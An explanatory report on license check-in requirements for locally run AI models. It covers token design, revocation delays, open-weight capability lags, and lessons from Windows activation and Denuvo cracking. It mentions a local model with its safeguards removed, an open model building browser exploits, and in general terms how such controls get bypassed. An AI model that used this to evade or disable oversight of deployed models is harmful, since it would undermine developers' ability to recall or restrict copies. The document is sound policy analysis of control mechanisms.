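# Check-in requirements for AI models that run on local hardware, and their limits

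## What is a check-in requirement for a locally run model?

A check-in requirement is a rule or mechanism that makes software contact a server at intervals and stop working if the server does not renew its permission. Programmers also call this phoning home. Publishers of office programs, engineering tools and games have used it for decades, mostly to stop people from running copies they have not paid for. The idea is newer for AI models, where the aim is usually to give a company some of the power to switch off copies it has given out that it has over a model running on its own computers.

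### Hosted and local models

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers set during training. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, has about eight billion weights, which take up roughly 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. A separate program, the runtime, loads the weights and uses them to compute an answer to the user's input. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behavior. Fine-tuning is usually quick and cheap.

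A local model runs on hardware that its user controls, whereas a hosted model's weights and runtime sit on the provider's servers and users reach them over a network. Many local models are open-weight, meaning the developer has published the weights for download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as examples. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) writes that open weights matter because people can run and adapt a model "without ongoing dependence on a centralized provider", a dependence that a check-in requirement would bring back.

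A host can monitor use, limit it, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. A host can also act quickly. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), dated the same day, announced that the company had to disable both models for all its customers. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 about two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported. If the weights had been public, Anthropic could not have disabled the copies people had downloaded. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*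 (2026), a developer cannot retract a downloaded model and has no central point from which to observe how people use it.

### Where a check could sit

A weights file cannot check in by itself, because it is data. Many developers publish their models in a format called Safetensors, which PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes as a simple header followed by raw numbers, with no executable content. Such a file cannot open a network connection. The exception is an older format, pickle. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that loading a pickle file can run arbitrary code. A publisher could use this to add a check, but engineers regard it as a security hole, and Hugging Face, which runs the largest public library of models, designed Safetensors to close it.

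So the check has to sit in whatever surrounds the weights, or else the developer has to train it into the model as behavior. The candidates are:

- Trained behavior: the model withholds useful answers unless the prompt contains a valid permission.
- Runtime: the program that loads the weights contacts the server first, and stops computing when permission lapses.
- Operating system: the system refuses to start a runtime that lacks a current permission.
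- Chip: the processor slows down or stops when its own license runs out.

A model trained to ask for permission can only output the request, so another program has to send it to a server and bring back the reply. A related design builds a lock into the weights and needs no server. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes a secret key that rearranges a small part of the model's parameters to unlock extra abilities, while people without the key get the public version from the same file. The experiments used models of 180 million and 650 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The key controls who gets an ability in the first place, but without a check-in there is no obvious way to take the ability back from someone who already has the key.

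### One check-in, step by step

Suppose a runtime on a laptop needs permission to run version 3 of some model. It sends the license server a request containing an account key, an identifier for the laptop and the version number. The server checks that the account's permission has not been revoked and that version 3 is not on a list of faulty releases. If both checks pass, it returns a token, which is a short, digitally signed statement such as "this laptop may run version 3 until noon on March 14".

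The server signs the token with a private key that it never shares. The runtime holds the matching public key, which can verify a signature but cannot create one. The laptop can then go offline, because it can verify the token and compare the expiry date with its own clock. The runtime sends a new request near the expiry date, and the server either issues a new token or refuses. If it refuses, the software stops, either immediately or when the old token expires.

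Microsoft already sells closed AI models with roughly this kind of check. Microsoft's *Install and run containers* covers Document Intelligence, a set of models that extract text and figures from invoices, receipts and identity documents. Customers download the models as containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs) and run them on their own machines. To start, a container needs an account key and the address of a billing server, and it then reports usage about every 10 to 15 minutes. Microsoft's sample message contains the container's type, version and identifier, a meter reading and the time. The container does not send Microsoft the customer's documents. Possible results include that the key is valid or invalid, that the account has used up its quota, and that the customer is not authorized to use the container.

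### What a check-in could be for

Microsoft's check is mainly for billing. A check-in for an AI model could serve at least four purposes, each with different system requirements.

Usage reports are the least demanding, because the software only has to send a message, which can be delayed. Recalling a faulty version requires more, because the request has to state the version and the server has to be able to refuse the request, ideally while offering a corrected version. Microsoft lets customers choose when to update their containers. Revocation means withdrawing permission from a particular account or device, and it works only if the software stops. This is the closest a local model could come to what the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require of large AI companies. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, those companies would have to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems.

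User identity is probably the hardest thing for a check-in to establish, because a device number or a paid account does not show who is using the model. The order of June 2026 concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled the models for everyone to comply. A publisher whose check-in recorded only devices would be in the same position, able to stop all users but unable to stop only those an order covers.

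### When the server cannot be reached

The designer has to decide beforehand what the software does when it can't check in, for example because the laptop is on a plane or the license server has crashed. If the software keeps running, the requirement is enforced only on machines that stay connected. If it stops, any network fault also stops the model from working, which is a particular problem for local models because many people choose them to work offline. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) mentions use in remote areas and on airplanes, and by hospitals and law firms that want to keep confidential text off outside servers.

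What the software should do after a missed check-in depends on the purpose of the check-in. Software that only reports usage can store its records and send them later, but if it has to respond to a revocation, it must eventually stop running. Otherwise, the user could avoid revocation by staying offline.

A Microsoft container that cannot reach the billing server tries ten times, at the usual interval of 10 to 15 minutes, and then stops serving requests until the connection returns. This gives customers a grace period of between 100 and 150 minutes. The license terms are stricter and do not permit customers to run these containers unconnected at all.

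Microsoft sells a separate product for customers who have no connection. *Containers in disconnected (offline) environments* describes a license file that the customer downloads once, while connected. The container runs until the file expires, and writes its usage records to a local disk. In effect, the file is a single long-lasting token. Microsoft limits access to strategic customers and partners with a suitable reason, such as having no internet or being under strict rules against sending data to the cloud, and it charges in advance for a calendar-year commitment. The license file also serves as a key that decrypts certain files inside the container, so a container without it can't read those files.

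### How long should a token last?

Some games from the publisher 2K check in every 14 days. This example uses a token that lasts as long, and assumes that devices renew only at expiry, that their renewal dates are spread evenly, and that there is no grace period. If a model's publisher revokes permission for a faulty version, a device that has just renewed keeps running for almost 14 days, while one whose token is about to expire stops almost at once. The delay averages 7 days and is never more than 14. Under the same assumptions, a token that lasts a time *T* gives an average delay of *T*/2 and a maximum of *T*.

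A one-hour token cuts the average delay to 30 minutes. But if the license server fails for two hours, every token expires during the failure and every device stops. With 14-day tokens, the same failure stops only the devices whose tokens expire in those two hours, which is about 0.6% of them (2 hours out of 336).

| Token lasts | Average delay of a revocation | Longest delay | Devices that a two-hour server failure stops | Requests per device per year |
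|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | all | 8,760 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | about 8% | 365 |
| 14 days | 7 days | 14 days | about 0.6% | 26 |
| 1 year | 6 months | 1 year | about 0.02% | 1 |

Early renewal reduces the trade-off. If a device renews its 14-day token every 7 days, the token always has at least 7 days left, so a two-hour server failure doesn't stop anyone from using the model. If the software also stops as soon as the server refuses to renew the token, a revocation takes effect on a connected device after 3.5 days on average and 7 days at most. A device that stays offline can still run the model for up to 14 days, and reducing that limit requires a shorter token.

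All of this arithmetic assumes that the software obeys the date on its token. Whether it does depends on who controls the software.

### Three cases

The first case is open weights that can run on any machine. The publisher supplies only the file, and the user chooses the runtime, operating system and hardware. A check in one runtime therefore affects only the people who use that runtime. The publisher can build a requirement into the weights only by training the model to follow it, and the user can change that behavior with further training.

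When a vendor puts closed weights on a customer's device, it also supplies the runtime, so it can encrypt the model file. Microsoft's containers are one example. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes another, an extension of the Safetensors format that makes a model file useless without a key. The file's header stays readable and contains the conditions of use. When a user loads the model, the loader sends this header to a remote key server, along with measurements of the machine if the conditions require them. The server checks the conditions and releases the master key, and the loader decrypts the weights. The delay is noticeable but tolerable, with a 32-billion-parameter model taking about 95 seconds to load, compared with 1.6 to 41 seconds for the ordinary file, depending on the software library. The design protects against someone who has the file but not the key.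 It offers no comparable protection against a customer whose machine has already received the key, and because the check happens at loading, a periodic check-in would need an additional mechanism.

In the third case, the chip itself needs permission, whatever model it is running. This applies to both open and closed weights, and the model's developer need not take part. The chip could work without a constant connection by verifying an offline license, a signed permission for a set amount of time or computation. However, Gomes concedes that data-center chips already in use, including ones with no such mechanism, will keep working for a long transition period.

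### Has anyone proposed check-ins for models?

In the basic version, an open-weight model must renew its permission every so many days. Nobody seems to have published a full proposal for this that specifies the interval, the server and the penalty. The closest in wording is a paper by Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District. It suggests three starting rules: "periodic compliance check-ins", signed records of large training runs, and a measure to stop unauthorized copying of the most capable models. The chip, rather than the model, would attest at regular intervals that it complies, and a licensing or oversight authority would verify this. A chip that missed its window would lose some capability rather than shut down at once. Gomes does not specify how long the window should be or which capabilities the chip would lose, and the delays in the table depend on both.

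*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes something closer to a check-in for the model itself, and much stricter than a periodic check-in. People could freely download a model and run it locally, but they would need the owner's permission for every query. The user computes a short code *h*(*x*) from the query *x* and sends it to the owner, who returns a token that is valid only for that query. With the token, the model's answer must be within a small distance ε<sub>utility</sub> of the original model's answer, and without it, the answer must differ from the original's by more than a larger distance ε<sub>robust</sub>. The paper also calls for a distributed model to be independent of its creator, which is hard to reconcile with per-query permission, because no new query could get a token if the owner's server closed for good.

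The working version, OML 1.0, tries to detect unlicensed use afterwards rather than block it. The owner fine-tunes the model to give secret answers to secret questions. Companies that offer the model to the public sign a license, put down a deposit and promise to report every use. Testers then slip the secret questions into ordinary traffic. If a company's service gives the correct secret answer but the company has no matching record of the query, it loses its deposit. If a company fails to report a fraction α of its queries, *n* such questions catch it with probability 1 − (1 − α)<sup>*n*</sup>, so 100 questions would expose a company that hides 5% of its traffic more than 99% of the time. The testers can only question services that are open to the public, so a copy running privately on someone's own computer never receives the questions.

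## How capable are models that run without a server?

The more a private copy of a model can do, the more it matters whether a check-in can reach it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best hosted one. But the largest open-weight models need server hardware, and those that fit on a laptop or a single graphics card are further behind, probably by six months to a year.

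### The lag behind hosted models

The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each model's score on an index of several benchmarks, Raschka found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored as high. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

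A lag measured this way drops when someone releases a strong open-weight model, then grows by a day every day until the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Lags at release have varied with no obvious trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

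Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reported a similar average in May 2026. Since January, the best open-weight models had trailed by four months, or 8 points, on its own index. That is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated a gap of about three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

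The lag is longer for some of the abilities that worry governments most. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on cybersecurity tasks. The best open-weight model on those tasks in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

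A model that is half a year behind can still do harm. In one study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

### Which machine can hold which model?

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to keep the model's weights in memory. The memory needed is roughly the number of weights, or parameters, multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Most people who run models at home use quantized versions, in which the weights are rounded to take up less space. At four bits, or half a byte, per weight, the same model needs 13.5 gigabytes.

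| Hardware | Example | Parameters | Parameters × 0.5 bytes | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3 billion | 1.15 GB | about 1.5 GB |
| Laptop or gaming card | Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 15 GB |
| Workstation | gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion | 58.5 GB | 63 GB |
| Server | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 1,560 GB |

The reported sizes are somewhat larger, partly because some weights use more than four bits each. For Kimi K3, the difference is about 160 gigabytes. Spheron, a company that rents out computing power, attributes it to parts such as the vision system and the router, which chooses the portion of the model to use. A long conversation takes up additional memory.

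ModemGuides' *Best Open-Source LLMs of April 2026 + Hardware Needed* (2026) gives the parameter count for the phone example, and Intelligibberish (2026) gives the memory in use. Phones can run narrow models as well as general-purpose ones like Google's Gemma 4 E2B. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal.

The sizes for the laptop and workstation rows come from *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), which compares models that fit on the most expensive MacBook Pro. That machine has 128 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold both models. An ordinary laptop with 32 gigabytes can hold only the smaller one.

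Kimi K3 would need the memory of 13 such MacBooks. Heavier rounding would reduce this, but not enough for the model to fit on one. One programmer compressed DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, to 80.8 gigabytes, or about 2.3 bits per parameter. At the same rate, Kimi K3 would take up about 800 gigabytes, which exceeds the combined memory of six MacBooks.

Lack of memory, more than lack of speed, keeps Kimi K3 from running on a laptop. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters at each step. According to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), it uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each word fragment it produces. At half a byte per parameter, the computer has to read 52 gigabytes per fragment. The newest MacBook Pro reads 614 gigabytes a second, so if its memory were big enough, it could produce up to about 12 fragments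 a second, which is slow but usable. But the model uses different parameters from one fragment to the next, so the computer needs quick access to all of them. Sokhansanj notes that users can keep part of a mixture-of-experts model in ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than a graphics card's. Even so, they would need far more of it than a normal computer has.

### Kimi K3, an open model that needs a server

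Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and released the weights on July 27. Fortune called it the largest open-weight language model available, ahead of DeepSeek V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. To serve many users efficiently, Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialized chips that data centers use for AI, but the minimum is much lower. Dell's page for Kimi K3 lists a server with NVIDIA's B300 chips as the compatible machine. A company could put such a server in its own machine room, but few individuals would buy one.

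By Moonshot AI's own account, Kimi K3 was behind two hosted models overall, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's results vary by task:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hard-to-find facts on the web (BrowseComp) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Using a computer's command line (Terminal Bench 2.1) | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| Difficult software projects (FrontierSWE) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
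| Expert questions without tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |

Many of these numbers come from the models' developers, and Moonshot AI did not use the same supporting software for every model, so small differences mean little. Blind comparisons by users give some independent support. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that, in tests by the evaluator Arena, developers preferred Kimi K3 to every leading American model for building the visible part of websites. In Arena's broader text ranking, Kimi K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol.

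Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a clause in Moonshot AI's license that does not affect most users. It applies to businesses that sell access to the model and, together with their affiliates, take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. These businesses need a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use. The clause creates a legal duty for large hosts, but it does not make the software request permission from a server.

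Other companies began hosting Kimi K3 on the day of its release, when Willison counted seven providers on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many hosts. So people who can't run the model at home can still use it on servers that Moonshot AI doesn't control.

### How quickly does the same performance fit on a smaller machine?

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models running on one NVIDIA RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card that cost under $2,500, matched the best performance of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warned that the lag may be somewhat longer in real use, because developers of small open models are more likely to have optimized them for particular benchmarks.

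Mozilla's figures for September 2026 also show that open models that fit on smaller hardware score much lower. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, the best open model trailed the leading closed model by three points. The best open model that fits on a single server trailed it by ten points, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor trailed it by 23. These gaps do not translate directly into months, but they suggest that the lag of the best open-weight model is a poor guide to the capability of models people can run on one graphics processor.

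The smaller models are improving quickly, though. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory, the top configuration from May 2024 to May 2026. Over that period, the score on an earlier version of the same index rose from 10 to 47. The paper describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but a model with twice the score is not necessarily twice as capable. The scores also come from full-precision versions run on servers, and a four-bit copy typically scores one to three points lower.

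Comparing two models from the series avoids the first problem. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B, which takes up 63 gigabytes and scores 33, in August 2025. Less than nine months later, Alibaba released Qwen3.6 27B, which takes up 15 gigabytes and scores 46. A user could therefore get better results with about a quarter of the memory, and move from a workstation to a gaming card.

Some local models get part of their ability from distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. Sokhansanj describes how DeepSeek used R1's output to fine-tune versions of Llama and Qwen that run on local machines. Building the large model still takes a data center, but running the small ones doesn't. A check-in on the large model would not affect a small one already trained this way.

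### How many people use open-weight models?

In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and SlashData, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of real-world AI use but 4% of revenue.

Chinese companies make many of the most popular open-weight models. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most text through OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Acta Verum (2026) reports that Chinese models also lead in downloads. Proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models would therefore affect much of what people now use.

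None of these figures measures local use. OpenRouter's traffic goes to hosted copies, and the survey counts developers who use open models in any way, including through a host. Download counts are also a poor measure, because someone can download a file and never run it, or copy it to a thousand machines. A model on a disconnected laptop leaves no public record, so nobody knows how many copies a check-in would have to reach.

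### Did AI governance assume data centers?

Sokhansanj argued in 2025 that AI regulation and technical safeguards were both based on the assumption that models run in large companies' data centers, where a regulator knows whom to hold responsible. To find out what people were doing with local models, a regulator would have to monitor personal computers, which Sokhansanj considers impractical and a violation of individual rights.

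In a small experiment not presented as rigorous, Sokhansanj asked hosted models, and local ones on a MacBook Pro, for false information about elections. The hosted models refused, except for one from the French company Mistral, which refused for French elections but not American ones. The local models generally complied. When asked for violent political content, most local models also refused, except for a version of Qwen3-8B from which somebody had removed the safeguards. Running a model locally does not by itself remove its restrictions, but nobody can stop a user from choosing a version without them.

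The most capable open models, such as Kimi K3, are now too large for personal computers, which seems at first to count against the argument. Sokhansanj acknowledges that DeepSeek-R1 in its original form already needed several servers, and that running open models in data centers takes investment and a physical presence, which make oversight easier. For models of this size, the old assumption still partly holds, because a company that rents out servers knows who is paying, even if it doesn't know which model the customer is running.

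That leaves the smaller models, and organizations that can run Kimi K3 without any host, on servers they own and keep on their own premises. If Epoch AI's estimate still holds, a gaming card will be able to run models that perform as well as today's server models within about a year. A check-in requirement that covered only server chips could have applied to Kimi K3 in July 2026, but not to Qwen3.6 27B, which had been running on gaming cards since April.

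## What happened when games, media and office software had to ask a server?

Software publishers have required customers' copies to contact a server since at least 2001. When everything the product needed was on the customer's computer, people usually got past the requirement, sometimes on the day of release and sometimes only after years. Requirements lasted longer when part of the product ran on the publisher's server or when the publisher controlled the hardware.

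### Activation in Windows and Office

Microsoft introduced product activation in 2001. A new copy of Windows XP sent Microsoft the product key and a summary of the computer's hardware. Customers without a connection could read a code to an agent over the telephone. If a customer did neither within 30 days, Windows stopped working until the customer activated it. Windows also checked the hardware at every start, and customers normally had to activate again once they had changed six of the ten components on Microsoft's list.

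A British security company, Bit Arts, got past activation that same year. Microsoft had also exempted businesses that bought licenses in bulk, and by 2003 some of their keys had leaked, letting other people skip activation too. Microsoft ended the exemption with Windows Vista, but people found ways around activation in Vista in 2007 and in Windows 7 in 2009.

Over the same years, Microsoft made the penalty milder. Windows XP had locked customers out, but later releases of Vista only showed a notice and a black desktop. Since Windows 8, an unactivated copy has displayed a watermark and blocked changes to a few settings, such as colors. Office has stayed stricter, and after a grace period people can open their documents but not edit them.

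Activation can discourage a customer from lending the disc to a friend, but it normally happens only once, so unlike a check-in, it can't disable a copy that is already working. If Microsoft blocks a key after a copy has activated, that copy keeps running until somebody reinstalls it.

### Music, videos and e-books

Some music sellers tried to disable files they had already delivered. Later versions of Microsoft's Windows Media DRM supported subscriptions in which downloaded songs stopped playing after the customer canceled. Programmers released tools that removed the restriction. The record company EMI gave up copy protection on CDs in January 2007, saying the results did not justify the costs, and by about 2009 Apple was selling its music without DRM.

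In November 2007, videos that fans had bought from Major League Baseball before 2006 became unplayable because of a change to the servers that validated the licenses. In 2009, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Animal Farm* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindles and refunded the price. This is probably the clearest case of a seller recalling something from its customers' devices. Amazon could do this because it controlled the Kindle's software as well as the books, but it could only reach Kindles that connected.

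In the 2010s, streaming largely replaced downloads. A streaming company keeps the collection on its own servers and can end a customer's access at any time, much as the host of an AI model can.

### Games that had to stay online

In 2010, the French publisher Ubisoft began selling PC games that needed a constant connection, even for people playing alone. Crackers reportedly broke the copy protection on one of the first, *Silent Hunter 5*, on the day it came out. Ubisoft's authentication servers failed that March. In September 2012 the company said it would stop using the requirement, though it later brought the requirement back for games such as *The Crew*.

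*SimCity*, a city-building game released in March 2013, also needed a connection, which caused serious problems at launch. Its developer, Maxis, first defended the requirement by saying that the game relied on remote servers for some of its processing, but only the social features and the links between players' cities needed those servers. Maxis ended the requirement in 2014, about a year after release, by adding an offline mode.

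### Denuvo before 2026

Denuvo is a protection system that publishers have used in PC games since 2014. It makes a game's program harder to alter and requires online activation when the player first starts the game. According to Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected*, that activation normally lasts until the player's hardware or software changes, so the original design, like that of Windows, had no regular check-in.

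People can defeat Denuvo either with a crack, which removes it from the game, or with a bypass, which leaves it in place but gets a pirated copy to run.

Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* says the time crackers needed to defeat Denuvo fell steadily from months to weeks to days, until they were defeating games around launch day. Raevenlord reported in *Another Denuvo Version Falls* that crackers had defeated *Hitman 2*, a 2018 game, days before its official release.

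But the decline can't have been as steady as Techdirt suggests. McNally (2026), in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks*, recalls a long period when Denuvo was the only way to keep a big new PC game off piracy sites in the first minutes after release. The protection also lasted for years on some games. *Mortal Kombat 1* came out in 2023, and a cracker didn't release a version without Denuvo until September 2026, although people could already bypass the protection by then.

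These differences make it hard to predict how long any new protection will last. The same product lasted for years in one game and was cracked before release in another.

### The 14-day check

In late 2025, two groups, MKDev and DenuvOwO, produced a bypass that worked on most Denuvo games. Meanwhile, an anonymous cracker, voices38, was removing Denuvo completely from some recent releases, including *Resident Evil Requiem*. In late April 2026, a Reddit list of games that nobody had cracked or bypassed reached zero. The list excluded virtual-reality games, according to GamingOnLinux (2026), and games that need a server connection, according to Techdirt.

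Around the same time, the publisher 2K reportedly added a check-in to *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*. Notebookcheck credits a developer of the bypass with discovering the check-in. Video Games Chronicle's *As hackers say they’ve cracked Denuvo DRM* reports that each copy holds a 14-day token that the player has to renew online.

A check-in for a local AI model would use almost exactly this design. According to Tom's Hardware, the existing bypass could not get around it, because the reply has to come from Denuvo's servers. A full crack, however, could remove the code that makes the check, so even if the tokens are impossible to imitate, they protect the game only while the program still requests them.

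Did the three games hold? Nobody seems to have reported either way. More general evidence from the following months is bad for Denuvo:

- In August, Corsetti (2026), in *Crimson Desert Denuvo DRM removed*, reported that another big 2026 release had fallen.
- At the end of August, 2K released the next game in its basketball series, *NBA 2K27*, without Denuvo. According to PlayGround.ru's *Irdeto теряет клиентов*, this was the first time in several years. (Irdeto is the company that owns Denuvo.)
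- On September 5 and 6, crackers released versions of six more games without Denuvo, five of them by voices38. Notebookcheck's *Mortal Kombat is 1 of 6 Denuvo games cracked in 24 hours* adds that *Pragmata* had lasted about a month and *LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* had barely gone on sale.
- Around the start of October, 2K's parent company removed Denuvo from a golf game, as reported in PlayGround.ru's *Take-Two удалила защиту Denuvo из PGA TOUR 2K25*.

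2K dropped Denuvo for *NBA 2K27*, which is weak evidence that the 14-day check failed. The company would have had a good reason to use the check again if it had clearly worked, but cost or customers' complaints could also explain the decision.

Crackers had setbacks too. Sobiraj (2026) reports in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* that DenuvOwO, which had bypassed the protection on more than 60 games, disbanded in late September after Denuvo sued voices38. Very few people seem able to do this work. Notebookcheck writes that before September, pirates had relied almost entirely on voices38 for full cracks. The supply of new cracks is therefore fragile, though copies already in circulation are unaffected. Sobiraj also reports that another group, RUNE, can now defeat Denuvo.

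### Why was a short delay worth paying for?

Publishers bought Denuvo knowing that crackers would probably defeat it eventually. *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, by William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina, estimated what they gained from it. According to heise online's *Games*, the study covered 86 Denuvo games released on Steam, the largest store for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

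A simple comparison of cracked and uncracked games could mislead, because crackers might target the most popular games first. Volckmann therefore checked whether any characteristics of a game predicted an early crack. TechSpot reports that popularity, price, genre and style of play did not appear to. So Volckmann treated the date of a crack as random, and compared revenue after a crack with the revenue of similar games that were still protected. Publishers rarely release sales figures, so Volckmann estimated them from Steam reviews and player counts.

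A game lost about 20% of its total revenue when Denuvo was cracked in the first week, about 5% when it was cracked after six weeks, and close to zero when it was cracked after twelve. The FPS Review's *Piracy Causes a 20% Drop in Game Revenue, Denuvo DRM Research Finds* quotes the 20% figure from the paper's abstract, and Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* gives the six-week figure.

Press accounts differ on the average loss from a crack. Slashdot reports 19%. The paper's abstract instead gives the share of revenue that Denuvo protected, with a mean of 15% and a median of 20%. Heise online reports those two numbers as the fall in revenue during the first twelve weeks. The first-week and twelve-week figures do not depend on which reading is right.

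A simple model shows why the loss shrinks so quickly. Suppose that once a game is cracked, piracy takes a fixed share *p* of all the revenue still to come. If *R*(*t*) is the fraction of total revenue that the game has yet to earn *t* weeks after release, the loss from a crack in week *t* is

*L*(*t*) = *p* × *R*(*t*).

At release, all the revenue is still to come, so *R*(0) = 1, and a 20% loss means that *p* is 20%. A 5% loss after six weeks then means that *R*(6) is a quarter. If remaining revenue falls by the same proportion each week, it halves every three weeks, and a sixteenth is left after twelve weeks. The predicted loss is 20% of that sixteenth, or about 1.3%, which fits Volckmann's finding of almost no effect.

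Publishers seem to reason in much the same way. TechSpot notes that Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix use Denuvo for the launch period and often remove it some months later. For them, protection that lasts three months provides nearly all the benefit they need, even if it then fails completely.

### Would a delay be worth as much for a dangerous capability?

The pattern in games probably doesn't generally carry over to AI models, because the harm people can do with a model isn't concentrated in its first few weeks. Suppose a model can help with some kind of crime, and criminals use it at a constant rate for three years, until better defenses or newer models make it irrelevant. The table compares this case with the game revenue model above.

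| Protection lasts | Game revenue still to come | Misuse still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 0 weeks | 100% | 100% |
| 6 weeks | 25% | 96% |
| 12 weeks | 6% | 92% |

Twelve weeks of protection covers 94% of the game's revenue but prevents only 8% of the misuse, assuming a three-year period of misuse. If that period were six months, twelve weeks of protection would prevent 46%.

The rate of misuse could also rise over time. As hardware improves, more people can run a given model, and they develop better ways to use it.

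A short delay could still help a lot in at least two cases. One is when defenders can use the time. For example, if a check-in had kept attackers from using GLM-5.3 until most people had updated Firefox, the attacks it built from the browser's security fixes would have been of little use. But the delay has to last as long as the defense takes, and some defenses take years.

The other case is a model that is ahead of everything people can download freely. Free models currently lag by about three months, so a check-in that lasted twelve weeks would restrict such a model's abilities for most of the time before a free equivalent appeared. After that, even a perfect check-in on this model would do little to limit those abilities.

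Games and AI models also differ in how many people must bypass the check to do serious damage. A publisher can tolerate a few thousand pirates, because each costs it at most one sale. For some dangerous capabilities, a single person who bypassed the check could do great harm. An early crack that only a few experts could use would therefore matter little to 2K, but it could defeat the main purpose of a safety requirement.

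### One unprotected copy can supply everyone

In 2002, four Microsoft employees wrote a paper that explains why copy protection tends to fail for everybody once it fails for somebody. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, use "darknet" to mean all the ways in which people share digital files without permission, from swapping discs to file-sharing networks. Their argument rests on three assumptions:

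1. Some of the people who receive a widely distributed file will have it in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy a file if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link these people to each other.

A protection can fail widely after a single expert removes it, because everybody else can copy the result without any expertise. This matches what happened with Denuvo, where one anonymous person supplied most of the full cracks.

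A product is more likely to leak when it has more customers. Suppose each of *n* customers has a chance *q* of removing the protection and sharing the result, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *q* is one in 100,000, the probability of a leak is 99.995% with a million customers and about 0.1% with a hundred. The assumption of independence is crude, but Biddle and colleagues also take the audience into account. They limit their argument to products sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and exclude military and industrial secrets. Their argument therefore applies less to products like Microsoft's offline containers, which only approved customers can get.

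"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" lists five things a darknet needs: a source of new files, a network to carry them, devices that can use them, a way to search, and storage. For open-weight models, the publisher supplies the files by posting the weights. Hugging Face provides search and storage, legally and in public.

Network speed limited file-sharing in 2002, when most file-sharing users still had 56-kilobit modems. At that speed, the 15 gigabytes of Qwen3.6 27B would take about 25 days to download. At 100 megabits a second, they would take 20 minutes, and even Kimi K3's 1,560 gigabytes would take only about 35 hours.

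Devices are now the main limit, at least for the largest models. In 2002, almost any computer could play a copied song, but few people today own a machine that can run Kimi K3.

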